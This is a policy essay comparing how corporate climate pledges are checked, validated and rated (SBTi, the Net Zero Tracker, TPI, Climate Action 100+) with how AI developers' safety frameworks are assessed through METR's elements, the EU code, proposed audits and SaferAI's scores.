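Nobody seems to publish an annual pass rate for AI safety frameworks, but there are three obvious sources for a checklist. The eight Seoul commitments cover assessing risks, setting thresholds, choosing safeguards, deciding what to do when a model exceeds a threshold, investing in the ability to do all this, internal governance, public transparency, and explaining what part outsiders play. METR identified nine common elements in developers' frameworks. The safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice sets detailed requirements for signatories' frameworks.

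METR's nine elements are the easiest to use as a checklist, because METR recorded which frameworks contained each one. The elements are capability thresholds, security for model weights, deployment safeguards, conditions for halting deployment, conditions for halting development, drawing out a model's full abilities in tests, the timing of tests, accountability, and a process for updating the framework. In METR's March 2025 edition, five of the twelve frameworks (Anthropic's, OpenAI's, Google DeepMind's, Microsoft's and G42's) had all nine. Meta's and Amazon's each lacked one.

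METR originally found the nine elements by looking for what Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks had in common, so those three were bound to pass. Only two of the other nine did, so the overall result of five out of twelve exaggerates the contrast with the 11% that met the climate criteria. Those criteria came mainly from outside views of what companies ought to do, which is a better way to design a test, though METR was describing current practice and didn't present its list as a standard.

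The table matches each climate criterion with its closest AI counterpart. These matches are inferred from the documents, not taken from an established scheme.

| Net-zero criterion | Closest AI counterpart | Basis for the counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Formally adopted target | A final framework that is in force | Seoul commitments, EU code |
| Net-zero year by 2050 | None | None |
| Interim target | A schedule of evaluations | METR, EU code |
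| Published plan | Specific safeguards for each threshold | Seoul commitments, METR, EU code |
| Annual progress report | A report on each model's tests and safeguards | Seoul commitments, EU code |
| Clear use of carbon credits | Clear rules for discounting risks that other models already pose | Inferred from Meta's framework |
| All greenhouse gases | All severe risk domains | EU code |
| Scopes 1, 2 and 3 | Training and internal use as well as public release | Seoul commitments, METR, EU code |

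The criterion of formal adoption can easily be applied to AI safety frameworks. One of the twelve frameworks in METR's set, from xAI, was still marked as a draft in March 2025, and a strict reader would have failed it on this criterion.

An evaluation schedule resembles an interim target because both require somebody to look at the facts well before any disaster. But the schedule only fixes when to test, without the result that an interim target requires a company to have achieved by then. The EU code goes a little further by having developers estimate when a model will reach the next tier of risk. Outsiders can later compare that estimate with what happened, although the developer hasn't promised that it will come true.

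Just as a net-zero pledge should cover all greenhouse gases, an AI safety framework should cover all severe risks. In March 2025, five of the twelve frameworks METR reviewed covered all three of the usual domains (biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research). Anthropic's, for example, left out cyberattacks, and Meta's left out automated AI research. Full coverage is harder to define for AI than for emissions. UN climate rules name the greenhouse gases that count, and companies can convert each into an equivalent amount of carbon dioxide and add them up, but there is no agreed list of severe AI risks and no common unit for measuring them. The EU code at least specifies four domains that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

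Covering internal use is like covering scope 3 emissions, because a narrow promise would leave out the harm from either. A framework that applies only to public releases would let a developer use a dangerous model in its own research for months without safeguards. The Seoul commitments include assessing risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training, which leaves developers a lot of discretion. A good checklist would have a separate item on internal use, since a framework can easily mention testing during training without restricting how staff use the model.

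Carbon credits offer the loosest parallel, but it may be the most useful. A credit from a protected forest is worth something only if the trees would otherwise have been cut down. Companies and sellers can exaggerate that risk because nobody can observe what would have happened. Meta's framework sets its thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model might not reach the threshold if other available models could already provide the same help. This is a sensible way to measure the harm that one release adds, but it also depends on the developer's own judgement about what would happen otherwise. If several developers reason this way, each can cite the others' models to discount the risk from its own. A checklist could require developers to state when they discount risk like this, what they compare their model with, and whether they limit the discount.

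The 2050 deadline has no AI counterpart, because a framework's promises apply whenever a model reaches a threshold. The three AI sources also have no counterpart to the UN expert group's recommendation on lobbying, although a developer could publish a strong framework while lobbying against any law that would require it to follow one. The seven climate criteria include nothing like METR's conditions for halting development or its requirement to draw out a model's full abilities. In March 2025, each appeared in only seven of the twelve frameworks. These two are probably the most important items to keep in an AI checklist.

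METR's list shares the main weakness of the climate criteria, which is that a developer can include every element in its framework and still commit to very little. A developer could set its biological threshold at a model that designs and produces a new pathogen without human help, and test for that every three months. The threshold and schedule would both satisfy the list, but a model that gave a novice substantial help in producing a pathogen would not reach the threshold. Graded scores reveal some of this weakness.

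### The objection that checklists reward box-ticking

Harrow's second pledge illustrates the usual complaint about checklists, that companies learn which sentences assessors look for and add them. The easiest items improve first, the pass rate goes up, and a company that has changed only its wording gets the same result as one that has rebuilt its kilns. AI developers could do this at least as easily, since their frameworks are entirely text. All twelve frameworks already had METR's element on updating the policy, which takes a developer no effort to include and makes later changes easier.

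Some companies pass the checklist with weak pledges, which is a good reason not to treat a pass as an endorsement but a much weaker reason to ignore a failure. If a company won't specify which gases its pledge covers, or whether it will rely on credits, nobody can check the pledge. Nearly nine in ten companies with net-zero targets still fail on at least one such basic point, so the checklist still separates companies.

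Box-ticking can also have some value, because it can make a company disclose what it plans to do. Harrow's first pledge used the words "may use", which left its intentions unclear. To pass, the company had to write down a 60% cap, and any journalist can now point out how high that is. Similarly, an AI developer that had to state what it compares its models with when it discounts a risk would open that comparison to criticism. This benefit depends on somebody reading the text, and it is smaller for items such as formal adoption, where a tick reveals almost nothing.

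Checklist writers can respond by making the criteria harder to meet. Straub and colleagues already record four further details about each plan: how far the company will apply each measure, whether the measures cover every scope in the target, when the company will review them, and how much they are expected to cut emissions. A company would find it difficult to provide the last of these without some real planning. But each change to the criteria breaks the comparison with earlier years, as happened after 2022. An organisation that tightens its criteria should therefore report results under both the old and new versions for at least a year.

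A checklist also adds less for AI because there are fewer companies to assess. The Tracker's volunteers need simple criteria because they assess about 2,000 companies. Only about a dozen AI developers have published full frameworks, and an expert could read all of them closely in a week or two. A pass-or-fail list still helps a customer or legislator check whether a framework has the minimum contents, but specialists have little reason to rely on one alone.

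## Third-party validation of targets and frameworks

To have a pledge validated, a company submits it to an outside body, usually pays for the review, and can advertise the result if the pledge passes. A checklist, by contrast, can be run by anyone without asking the company. The main validator of corporate climate targets is the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), which began in 2015 and is now a British charity. *SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard version 2.0 published*, a briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May, describes the SBTi's standard as the general benchmark for a credible net-zero commitment. AI safety frameworks have no validator of similar standing.

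### How a company gets a validated target

Harrow Ceramics, the invented tile maker, met all seven of the Net Zero Tracker's criteria with a promise to cut its operating emissions by only 5% between 2020 and 2030. Suppose Harrow now applies to the SBTi.

Under the first version of the SBTi's standard, which stays open until about the end of 2027, Harrow would first commit publicly to setting a target, then have two years to submit one. It would add up its emissions, calculate a target using the SBTi's method, and send both to SBTi Services, the charity's wholly owned subsidiary. Reviewers there would check the target against written criteria, such as how much of the company it covers and how fast emissions would fall. If the target passed, the SBTi would publish it on its online dashboard. Harrow would then report its emissions every year and review the target at least every five years.

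Harrow would not pass SBTi validation, because a 5% cut is far below the minimum. Its plan to buy carbon credits wouldn't help, since credits don't count as cuts towards the target. Validation is strict about the depth of cuts, which the Tracker's criteria don't cover.

However, the reviewers largely take the company's figures on trust. SBTi's *Corporate Net-Zero Standard V2.0* (2026) states that neither the SBTi nor any validation body it recognises independently verifies the emissions data companies provide. If Harrow had left a kiln out of its inventory, its validators could easily have missed the omission.

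### From a global carbon budget to a company target

Modellers use the global carbon budget to work out paths for the world's emissions, and the SBTi converts these paths into minimum rates of reduction for companies. Until April 2026, its general-purpose method required companies to cut scope 1 and 2 emissions by at least 4.2% a year between 2020 and 2030, according to Trellis' *After SBTi reset, some wonder if targets are still science-aligned* (2026). Over the decade, those cuts nearly match the 43% fall in global emissions by 2030 needed to limit warming to 1.5°C.

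The 4.2% is a share of base-year emissions, so the company cuts the same number of tonnes every year. A company that emitted 100,000 tonnes in 2020 would cut 4,200 tonnes a year and reach 58,000 tonnes in 2030. If it instead cut 4.2% of the previous year's emissions each year, the cuts would shrink and it would emit about 65,000 tonnes in 2030.

Because every company cuts by the same percentage, a company's share of the remaining budget depends on its share of past emissions. A dirty factory gets a larger allowance than a clean one that makes the same product. Haufe's *SBTi 2.0*, a German guide for companies, reports complaints that the system penalised pioneers, who had already made the easy cuts and had to cut further from a low starting point.

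For industries such as steel and cement, another SBTi method divides a sector-wide carbon budget among companies. Suppose the average cement maker emits 0.6 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of cement today, and the sector's path allows 0.45 in 2030 and 0.1 in 2050. In 2030 the sector will still have 70% of its gap to the 2050 level left to close, since (0.45 − 0.1) ÷ (0.6 − 0.1) = 0.7. A company that emits 0.8 today has a gap of 0.7 and may also have 70% of it left in 2030, so its target is 0.1 + 70% × 0.7 = 0.59. If the company expects its market share to grow from 10% to 12.5%, the method multiplies the remaining gap by 10 ÷ 12.5, or 0.8, which tightens the target to 0.49. Without this adjustment, a growing company could take the sector over its budget.

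The 4.2% rule required steeper annual cuts from companies that started late. They still had to reduce emissions 42% by 2030, so a company with a 2025 base year had to make ten years' cuts in five, at 8.4% a year. With a 2026 base year, the rate was 10.5%. The SBTi's *Corporate Net-Zero Standard V1.3.1 Method Appendix* (2026), which changed the rule that April, calls these rates far steeper than net zero by 2050 requires, or than is technically feasible.

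The new rule divides the total cut a company needs by the years it has left. For scope 1, a company must cut 90% by 2050, which from a 2025 base year is 90 ÷ 25, or 3.6% a year. The SBTi kept 4.2% as a minimum, so that rate applies instead. For scope 2, the SBTi assumes that power grids will be clean by 2040, so the rate is 100 ÷ 15, or 6.7% a year. The table applies each rule to a company that emitted 100,000 tonnes in 2025.

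| Rule | Annual cut | Emissions allowed in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | 8.4% | 58,000 tonnes |
| From April 2026, half scope 1 and half scope 2 | 5.1% | about 74,300 tonnes |
| From April 2026, scope 1 only | 4.2% | 79,000 tonnes |
| Draft method for version 2.0, scope 1 only, no leftover emissions in 2050 | 4.0% | 80,000 tonnes |

Version 2.0 doesn't appear to keep the 4.2% minimum. The draft methods for SBTi's *Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 2.0* (2026), which were open for comment until August, draw a straight line from the company's latest emissions to its net-zero level, with no separate floor in the general method. By coincidence, the early users will get almost the old rate anyway, because a company with a 2026 base year has 24 years left and must cut 4.2% a year. With a 2030 base year, it must cut 5%. (The draft's own worked example has a slip. It takes 15 tonnes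 from 80 and gets 60, so an imaginary company's required cut comes out at 26.6% when it should be about 21.7%.)

The April change probably made validated targets more achievable, but it also weakened their link to the carbon budget. The late starter with only scope 1 emissions may now emit about 52,500 tonnes more between 2025 and 2030 than under the old rule. An SBTi spokesperson told Trellis the level of ambition is unchanged, because companies must still reach net zero by 2050. But warming depends on total emissions, which can rise even if the end date stays the same. Pierre-Victor Morales-Aubry of the Carbon Trust, a consultancy that helps companies set targets, pointed out that calling a target "1.5-degree-aligned" assumes warming would stay within 1.5°C if every company set and met one. He said this assumption might no longer be true.

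### Reach

The SBTi has persuaded many companies to submit their targets for review. Cleanfax's *More Companies Committed to Validated Emission Targets* reports that 9,764 had validated targets at the end of 2025, 40% more than a year earlier. Japan had the most (2,091), followed by the UK (1,363) and the United States (943). By June 2026, the total had passed 11,000.

This growth came while the Net Zero Tracker's count of large companies with net-zero targets was levelling off. Both trends can be right because the SBTi also validates small companies, and a validated target need not be a net-zero target. A company can get approval for a five-year target alone, and a full net-zero target remains optional for all companies under the SBTi's version 2.0. Many readers of an annual report would therefore assume that SBTi validation implies more about a company's plans for 2050 than it does.

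Oil, gas and coal producers are mostly absent from SBTi validation. The SBTi has paused validation for companies directly involved in extracting fossil fuels until it finishes a method for them, and version 2.0 of its standard leaves the pause in place, according to National Law Review. Pausing is better than approving targets without a sound method, but it means the best-known validator has not assessed the pledges of ExxonMobil or Chevron, where an assessment would be especially useful.

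### Disputes over the SBTi

Companies pay the SBTi to validate their targets, so it earns more when more companies apply, and fewer will apply if the rules are too hard. This pressure from clients as a group is a more serious concern than favoritism toward an important client, which seems unlikely when the SBTi has 11,000 companies on its books. After the April 2026 change, a consultant at the energy advisory firm Trio told Trellis that the new rule "reopens the conversation". She estimated that five to ten of her clients had recently walked away from the process because the old rules required such steep cuts. The SBTi had technical reasons for the change, but a validator that depends on fees will find it easier to act on reasons that also bring applicants back.

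In April 2024, the SBTi's trustees announced that they intended to let companies use environmental certificates, including carbon credits, against their scope 3 emissions. Many staff objected publicly that the board had bypassed the organisation's procedures for changing its standards, and the chief executive, Luiz Amaral, announced his departure that July. Version 2.0 is something of a compromise. Carbon credits can earn a company recognition in a voluntary programme but can't replace emissions cuts, while other certificates can count towards a target under certain conditions. Haufe gives the example of sustainable aviation fuel, where a company pays for cleaner fuel that may go into somebody else's plane. The company must show why it couldn't cut the emissions directly, and must report the certificates separately from its physical emissions.

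The two-year deadline for submitting a target led to another dispute. In early 2024 the SBTi marked the net-zero commitments of more than 200 companies, including Microsoft, Unilever and Walmart, as removed because they had missed it. The removals embarrassed the companies, which suggests that the listing had some value to them. They had also received credit for years for only promising to set a target. Version 2.0 starts with registration instead, but a company may still announce at that stage that it intends to set a target.

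The most serious criticism of the first version, which Haufe attributes to climate scientists and campaign groups, was that companies set targets but hardly anyone tracked whether they met them. Companies also didn't need an outside audit of their base-year emissions, against which the SBTi measured every later cut. Overstating those emissions makes a target easier to hit. If Harrow overstated its 2025 emissions by 10% and reported its 2030 emissions correctly, it could appear to have made nearly half of a 21% cut without reducing its emissions at all.

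### Version 2.0 and "best efforts"

The SBTi published version 2.0 in June 2026, and companies can start using it in February 2027. Most of its new checks apply to Category A companies. This category covers large companies anywhere (at least €450 million in turnover or 1,000 employees) and medium-sized companies in rich countries.

A Category A company must get an independent auditor to give at least limited assurance on its base-year emissions across all three scopes. This addresses the problem of inflated base years, although limited assurance is the weaker kind. The company must also set separate targets for each scope, so it can no longer use cheap green electricity to offset a factory that still burns gas. It must publish a transition plan within 15 months of validation. The SBTi checks that the plan exists and has the required parts, but doesn't judge whether it would work.

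Targets will run in five-year cycles. Within 12 months of the end of a cycle, a validation body will assess the company's progress using a report from the company. For Category A companies, an independent auditor will have assured this report. This is the first time the SBTi has built a check on results into its process. The earliest full cycles will end around 2030, so it will be several years before anyone can see how strict these assessments are.

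NewClimate Institute, a research group that often criticises corporate climate claims, reviewed the standard in *The SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard v2.0*. The group credits the SBTi with stronger requirements for transparency and integrity but finds important gaps, including in the rules on electricity. A factory that runs at night can claim to use solar power if it buys enough certificates over the year. Earlier drafts would have required large users to match their consumption with clean power hour by hour, but the final version only requires them to report how far they do so (NewClimate Institute, 2026).

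The most disputed change is that companies now pursue their targets on a "best-efforts" basis. They must use every available means of cutting emissions, disclose what stopped them, and say what they are doing about it. Companies that do this and still miss their targets can stay in the system. According to the official questions and answers on SBTi's *Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 2.0* (2026), this approach already applies to targets set under version 1.

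ESG Today's *SBTi Releases Finalized New Corporate Net Zero Standard* reports that companies can remain in compliance even if they don't achieve their targets, which could be read as the SBTi making its targets optional. Almost any company that misses its targets can blame a late supplier or an unhelpful government, and outsiders will find it hard to prove that the company could have done more.

The rule can also be read as stricter than what came before. Haufe points out that companies could already carry on after missing a target, but must now show they did everything in their power to meet it. Their path to net zero also becomes steeper after a miss. A carmaker does depend on its customers' choices and on how they charge their cars, so expelling every company that missed its target would mainly encourage companies to set easier targets or none.

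The penalty for missing a target is mild, at least in the draft methods. A company with 100,000 tonnes of scope 1 emissions in 2025 must cut 4,000 tonnes a year, which would take it to 80,000 in 2030 and zero in 2050. If it has cut nothing by 2030, its new target line starts at 100,000 and falls by 5,000 tonnes a year, still reaching zero in 2050. Its 2035 target is then 75,000 tonnes instead of 60,000. Even if it meets every later target, it will emit 1.5 million tonnes by 2050 instead of 1.25 million. The standard describes a new base year as "a continuation, not a reset" of the company's progress, but the questions and answers refer to "periodic resetting of targets", which seems more accurate.

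Which reading proves right will depend largely on the SBTi's unfinished Assurance Manual, which is to set the minimum progress a company must have made before it can get another target validated. The sceptics will be right if the manual sets no meaningful minimum. A minimum of, say, half of the promised cut would put a lower limit on what counts as best efforts and exclude companies that do nothing.

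The "best efforts" wording also makes climate targets more like AI safety frameworks, in which companies have promised from the start to act in certain ways. To check whether a company used every available means, an outsider has to know what it could have done, and emissions data alone won't show that.

### Who checks an AI safety framework

No outside body validates the content of AI safety frameworks the way the SBTi validates targets. The governments that convened the Seoul commitments asked companies to publish frameworks but did not create a body to approve them. Researchers compare and grade the frameworks, mostly without the developers' involvement. The EU's AI Office, which receives frameworks from developers that signed the code of practice, is probably the closest thing to a reviewer.

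Checks on compliance are more developed, though still patchy. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed them as of December 2025 and found that most outside evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user. Evaluators tested models far more often than they examined how a company makes decisions. Developers took part voluntarily, under confidential contracts that let them influence when a test happened, what it covered and whether the results were published. They also often updated their systems without giving evaluators a chance to retest them.

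Some outside checks on AI developers were better. Government institutes in the UK and the United States tested models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed. METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's systems. All of these checks depended on the developer's agreement.

Brundage and colleagues propose a more formal system in which independent auditors, with secure access to confidential information, verify developers' safety claims and compare their practices with relevant standards. They distinguish four levels of assurance, based on how much an auditor must take on trust.

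| Level | Duration | What the auditor can do | Feasibility in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Test several versions of a system, with safety filters on or off; read selected documents; interview key staff | Possible, with early pilots done |
| 2: moderate | Months or more | Examine parts of the model's internals, training and testing logs and records of decisions; repeat some of the company's own tests | Expected by mid-2026, with investment |
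| 3: high | Several years | Inspect all models fully and look into any area of concern | Not yet feasible |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Verify the company's whole operation closely enough to catch active deception | Not yet feasible |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. An auditor at either level may well catch honest mistakes, but is less likely to catch a company hiding something. This matters for safety frameworks because the developer controls the tests. A level 1 auditor could find that a public model is below a threshold without learning that the company uses a stronger model internally.

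An auditor who examines only a company's safest product may report accurately on it and still mislead people about the company as a whole, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assess whole companies. The SBTi similarly requires a company to count the emissions of all its subsidiaries, which prevents it from submitting only its offices and leaving out a smelter.

Several of the proposal's co-authors work for organisations that test or insure AI systems, such as METR, Apollo Research and the AI Underwriting Company. These organisations could gain from a larger market for audits, but the co-authors' account of current practice is easier to believe because it is unflattering to existing evaluators.

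### Audit laws

Legislators have started to take up the idea. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. A requirement like this removes one of the main weaknesses of the current checks, which is that developers can decline them. But once a year is slow for this industry. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks if the system changes, and they recommend extra reviews after major releases and serious incidents.

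Two Californian bills, both introduced in 2025, approached the problem from other directions. In its original form, SB 813 would have had the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and a certified developer would have had a defence against some lawsuits. This would give developers a strong reason to seek certification, and an equally strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 concentrated on the auditors, who would have to enrol with a state agency that could receive complaints about them. The two bills would complement each other, since legal protection for certified developers is much safer when somebody is also watching the certifiers. (California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which legislators passed earlier, are mainly about disclosure, and the White House accord of September 2026 provides for external auditors but is voluntary.)

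An audit also needs a standard. If that standard is the developer's own framework, a developer that promised little will pass easily, while one with precise and demanding rules may fail. The SBTi spent its first decade checking the content of targets and is only now adding checks on delivery. AI policymakers could make the opposite mistake, with careful audits of whether companies follow frameworks that no third party has approved.

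### Validation without a unit of risk

Nobody could apply the SBTi's central calculation, which divides a carbon budget among companies, to AI. The calculation works because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, and because scientists can estimate both total global emissions and how much more is tolerable. AI risk has no equivalent unit, and nobody has measured the total risk.

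Suppose governments agreed that the tolerable chance of an AI catastrophe was 1 in 10,000 a year, and gave each of ten developers an equal share, 1 in 100,000. It would be nearly impossible to tell whether a developer was within its share. Aviation regulators set numerical limits on the probability of catastrophic failures, but engineers have long records of how often parts break. The risks from different developers also can't simply be added together. If one company has already released a model that helps people make a pathogen, a second model with the same ability may add little risk, whereas a single stolen model could cause most of the harm.

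Computing power is easy to measure and divide, but it is a poor guide to danger because better methods let developers build equally capable models with less of it. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI by what models can do rather than the computing power behind them, because abilities are more directly related to risk.

Much of what the SBTi validates doesn't involve dividing a budget either. Under version 2.0, a company can promise that a set share of its suppliers will have credible targets, and that it will close or replace its dirtiest equipment by certain dates. The SBTi compares these promises with a benchmark, and an AI validator could do much the same.

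A validator could start by certifying that a framework is clear enough to apply. For example, it might write ten imaginary test reports, give them to two groups of experts along with the framework, and ask each group whether the developer would have to pause. If the framework calls for a pause when a model offers "significant" help with a cyberattack, the groups will probably disagree often, and the validator should send the framework back. This would cost very little and wouldn't require agreement on how dangerous AI is.

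Next, the validator could set minimum thresholds. A developer's threshold for biological weapons might have to be at least as cautious as OpenAI's "High" level, where a model gives a novice meaningful help with a known threat. This would rule out a framework that only takes effect when a model can design a new pathogen unaided, which would meet METR's list of common elements. The validator could also require that developers test models before internal use as well as public release, that someone outside the product team can stop a launch, and that the framework explains why its safeguards would be sufficient.

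A validator that sets minimum thresholds needs an authority to cite for them. The SBTi could cite the IPCC's scenarios when companies complained that annual cuts of 4.2% were too much, and it has still come under pressure to relax its requirements. An AI validator could cite only the judgement of the experts it convened, and many of the best-qualified experts would work for developers. Governments could help by publishing their own thresholds. Until they do, a validator could more easily defend certifying that a framework is clear than certifying that it is strict enough.

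### Independence with a dozen clients

Unlike the SBTi, which can afford to lose almost any client, an AI auditor would depend heavily on each one. If three firms split the twelve developers with published frameworks equally, each would have four clients, and losing one would cost it a quarter of its income from this work. In practice, income would probably be more concentrated, since the largest developers would need the longest audits. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after its auditor approved misleading accounts, as a warning of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients.

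The problem goes beyond money because AI evaluators also need access to models, and a developer can punish a critical report by giving them less access next time. Staff also move easily between developers and the small organisations that evaluate them, so an auditor may be reporting on a future employer.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors disclose their financial ties, work under standard contracts, and observe a waiting period before moving to or from a job at a developer. They also want a body to oversee the auditors, like the one the United States set up for financial auditors after Enron, and an urgent search for other ways to pay auditors. Developers could pay into a common fund that a public body would use to hire and assign auditors, so that no developer could choose or dismiss its own. Large accounting or product-testing firms could withstand the loss of an AI client more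 easily than specialist auditors could, but they would need time to build the expertise.

Governments could also do more of the auditing themselves. Brundage and colleagues prefer mainly private auditors because governments struggle to hire enough specialists and to keep up with the industry. This argument is strong when there are thousands of companies to assess, as there are for the SBTi. But there are only about a dozen AI developers to assess, so a public institute might need only a few good teams, and the British and American institutes already have some of the right people. Such an institute would not depend on developers' fees, although it would be exposed to political pressure, especially in a country that wants its own developers to win.

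## Ratings of pledge and framework quality

A quality rating is a score that lets people compare one company's pledge or framework with another's. Unlike validators, raters choose whom to grade, seldom ask permission, and publish bad results as well as good ones. For example, the SBTi doesn't assess ExxonMobil or Chevron, but investors have rated both. Because raters work independently of the companies, they rely mostly on public documents and see less of a company than a good auditor would.

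### Three climate ratings

The Transition Pathway Initiative (TPI), the investor-led project behind Dietz and Hastreiter's data, rates large polluters on management quality and carbon performance. The management quality rating runs from level 0, for a company that doesn't acknowledge climate change as a business issue, to level 5, for one with a detailed transition plan. The carbon performance rating compares a company's emissions with the path its industry would follow under different climate scenarios.

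*Can investor coalitions drive corporate climate action?* (Hastreiter, 2024) explains how TPI measures carbon performance. TPI's analysts first decide which emissions matter most in a sector. For a power company, these come from generating electricity. For an oil company, they include emissions from customers burning its fuel. The analysts then divide those emissions by physical output, such as megawatt-hours of electricity, to get the company's carbon intensity. Dividing by revenue would be worse because revenue changes with prices. When energy prices jumped in 2022, oil companies' emissions per dollar of revenue fell even if their operations had not changed.

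The analysts then draw a line from 2014 to 2050, using reported figures for the past and the company's targets for the future. If a company has no target, they assume its intensity will stay the same. A second analyst reviews the work, and the company can comment before publication. In 2020, the Italian oil company Eni's targets implied an intensity of 29.46 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per megajoule in 2050. By the next year's assessment, Eni had announced a target of zero, so TPI's projection for 2050 fell to zero.

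Climate Action 100+ is a coalition of investors that presses about 170 of the world's largest corporate emitters to act on climate change. At its peak in 2023, it had the support of more than 700 investors with combined assets of $68 trillion (including some double counting). Since 2021 the coalition has published a Net Zero Company Benchmark, which draws on TPI's assessments. The benchmark has ten main indicators, including targets for different dates, investment plans, lobbying and board oversight, and a company can meet all, some or none of the criteria for each. Most of the indicators concern what a company has disclosed or promised.

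The Corporate Climate Responsibility Monitor, by NewClimate Institute and the campaign group Carbon Market Watch, covers far fewer companies in more depth. It grades transparency and integrity separately, since a company can be open about a poor plan. Its researchers look at how a company tracks its emissions, what its targets amount to without credits and accounting tricks, how it is cutting emissions, and what it does about the remaining emissions. The first edition, in 2022, rated 25 companies and gave none the top grade for integrity. The 2024 edition rated 51, and in 2025 the Monitor moved to separate studies of single industries, such as technology and fashion. This kind of rating would mark down a 5% interim target that passes the Net Zero Tracker's seven criteria, but it depends much more on the researchers' judgement.

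### Why raters disagree

*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022), the best-known study of disagreement between raters, compared six agencies that score companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters. The correlation between two agencies' scores averaged only 0.54, where 0 means the scores are unrelated and 1 means they move together perfectly. ESG ratings cover much more than climate pledges, so pledge ratings may agree more or less than this.

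Berg and colleagues split the disagreement between rating agencies into scope (which subjects a rater includes), measurement (how it assesses each subject) and weight (how much each subject counts). Measurement accounted for 56% of the divergence, scope for 38% and weight for 6%. So agencies disagreed mainly because they scored the same subject in the same company differently.

Here is how that can happen, using two invented steelmakers.

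| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Target for 2030 | 50% below 2020 | 25% below 2020 |
| Emissions cut by 2025 | 2% | 15% |
| Progress report | Long, detailed and audited | Two paragraphs |

Two raters who know all of these facts score "targets" and "progress" out of 100 and weight them equally. Both give Alder 80 and Birch 40 for targets. The first rater measures progress by emissions and gives Alder 10 and Birch 60, so Birch scores higher overall, by 50 to 45. The second measures progress by the quality of the progress report and gives Alder 90 and Birch 30, so Alder scores higher, by 85 to 35.

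Changing the weights or the scope can also reverse the order. If the first rater gave targets 70% of the weight, Alder would lead 59 to 46. If it left out progress altogether, Alder would lead 80 to 40.

Raters who answer different questions ought to disagree, so a low correlation doesn't show that any of them is wrong. But somebody who sees only a final score can't tell which question the rater was answering. Raters can mostly fix this by publishing the component scores and the evidence for them. Berg and colleagues also found what they call a rater effect, which is harder to fix. An agency with a good opinion of a company overall tended to score it higher on the individual categories as well.

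### What investors achieved with Climate Action 100+

Hastreiter tested whether Climate Action 100+ changed the companies it targeted. He used a difference-in-differences design, which compares changes at targeted companies with changes at similar companies over the same period. For example, if targeted companies cut emissions by 10% and the others by 7%, the estimated effect would be 3 percentage points. This assumes the two groups would have moved in parallel without the coalition, and their trends before it launched in December 2017 do look similar.

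The coalition picked its first 100 companies purely by the size of their emissions, and the companies couldn't opt in or out, which helps the study. In June 2018 it added 61 more, the Plus list, without publishing clear selection criteria. Investors told Hastreiter that they had chosen these for their strategic importance and for regional balance. They may therefore have favoured companies they already expected to respond.

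Hastreiter found no detectable effect of being targeted on companies' disclosure. He used a language model to count the climate-related sentences in the annual reports of 402 companies from 2014 to 2022. The estimated effect was a 0.14 percentage point increase in the share of sentences that were climate-related, with a standard error of 0.37. A separate check suggested that targeted companies did publish somewhat more complete emissions data, especially those on the Plus list.

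He also found no effect on carbon intensity up to 2022. The estimate was a slight increase of 0.06 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.05. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.04 to 0.16, so a large reduction is unlikely.

Companies did change their targets. The table shows the estimated effect on companies' target carbon intensity in each year, in standard deviations, with standard errors in brackets. A negative number means a more ambitious target.

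| Target year | All targeted companies | First 100 | Plus list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | −0.02 (0.07) | 0.04 (0.07) | −0.12 (0.10) |
| 2035 | −0.25 (0.12) | −0.07 (0.13) | −0.55 (0.20) |
| 2050 | −0.60 (0.23) | −0.37 (0.25) | −1.06 (0.40) |

The effect is larger for later dates, with no clear sign of one for 2025. Companies seem to have responded to pressure mainly with long-term promises, which Hastreiter warns could mean putting off most of the cuts.

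The effect is statistically clear only for the Plus list. The estimate for the first 100 companies' 2050 targets also points towards more ambition, but it is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. For the Plus list, the investors may have chosen companies that were about to set targets anyway, or they may have been good at spotting companies they could persuade, and the data can't separate these explanations.

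The study is a better test of investor pressure than of ratings. Investors had been meeting companies for more than three years before the benchmark appeared, so the results combine the effects of the meetings and the benchmark. TPI also rated the comparison companies, so the comparison would miss any effect its ratings had on all companies equally. The study would also understate the benchmark's effect if the benchmark led companies outside the coalition's list to improve. Five years may be too short for a steelmaker to replace its furnaces, and the coalition shifted its emphasis from targets to actual emissions cuts only in 2023.

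Hastreiter cites two studies that are more encouraging about ratings themselves. Chatterji and Toffel (2010) found that sustainability ratings can lead companies to improve, and Sharkey and Bromley (2015) found that the improvement may be larger when a company's competitors are rated too. This is at least mildly good news for AI, where the leading developers are nearly always rated together.

### SaferAI's scores

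*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed grading frameworks from A to F on seven criteria, supported by 21 indicators, when only four developers had published a framework. Some criteria covered the text, such as whether outsiders could understand the commitments, and others covered how likely the company was to comply and whether the staff responsible had enough authority. The paper did not grade any real companies, and later ratings have largely superseded it.

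SaferAI, a French non-profit, has produced the most detailed ratings of AI safety frameworks themselves. Its researchers, Stelling and colleagues, scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a developer identifies risks, decides what level of risk is acceptable and reduces risk, and who is in charge. The researchers give supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores.

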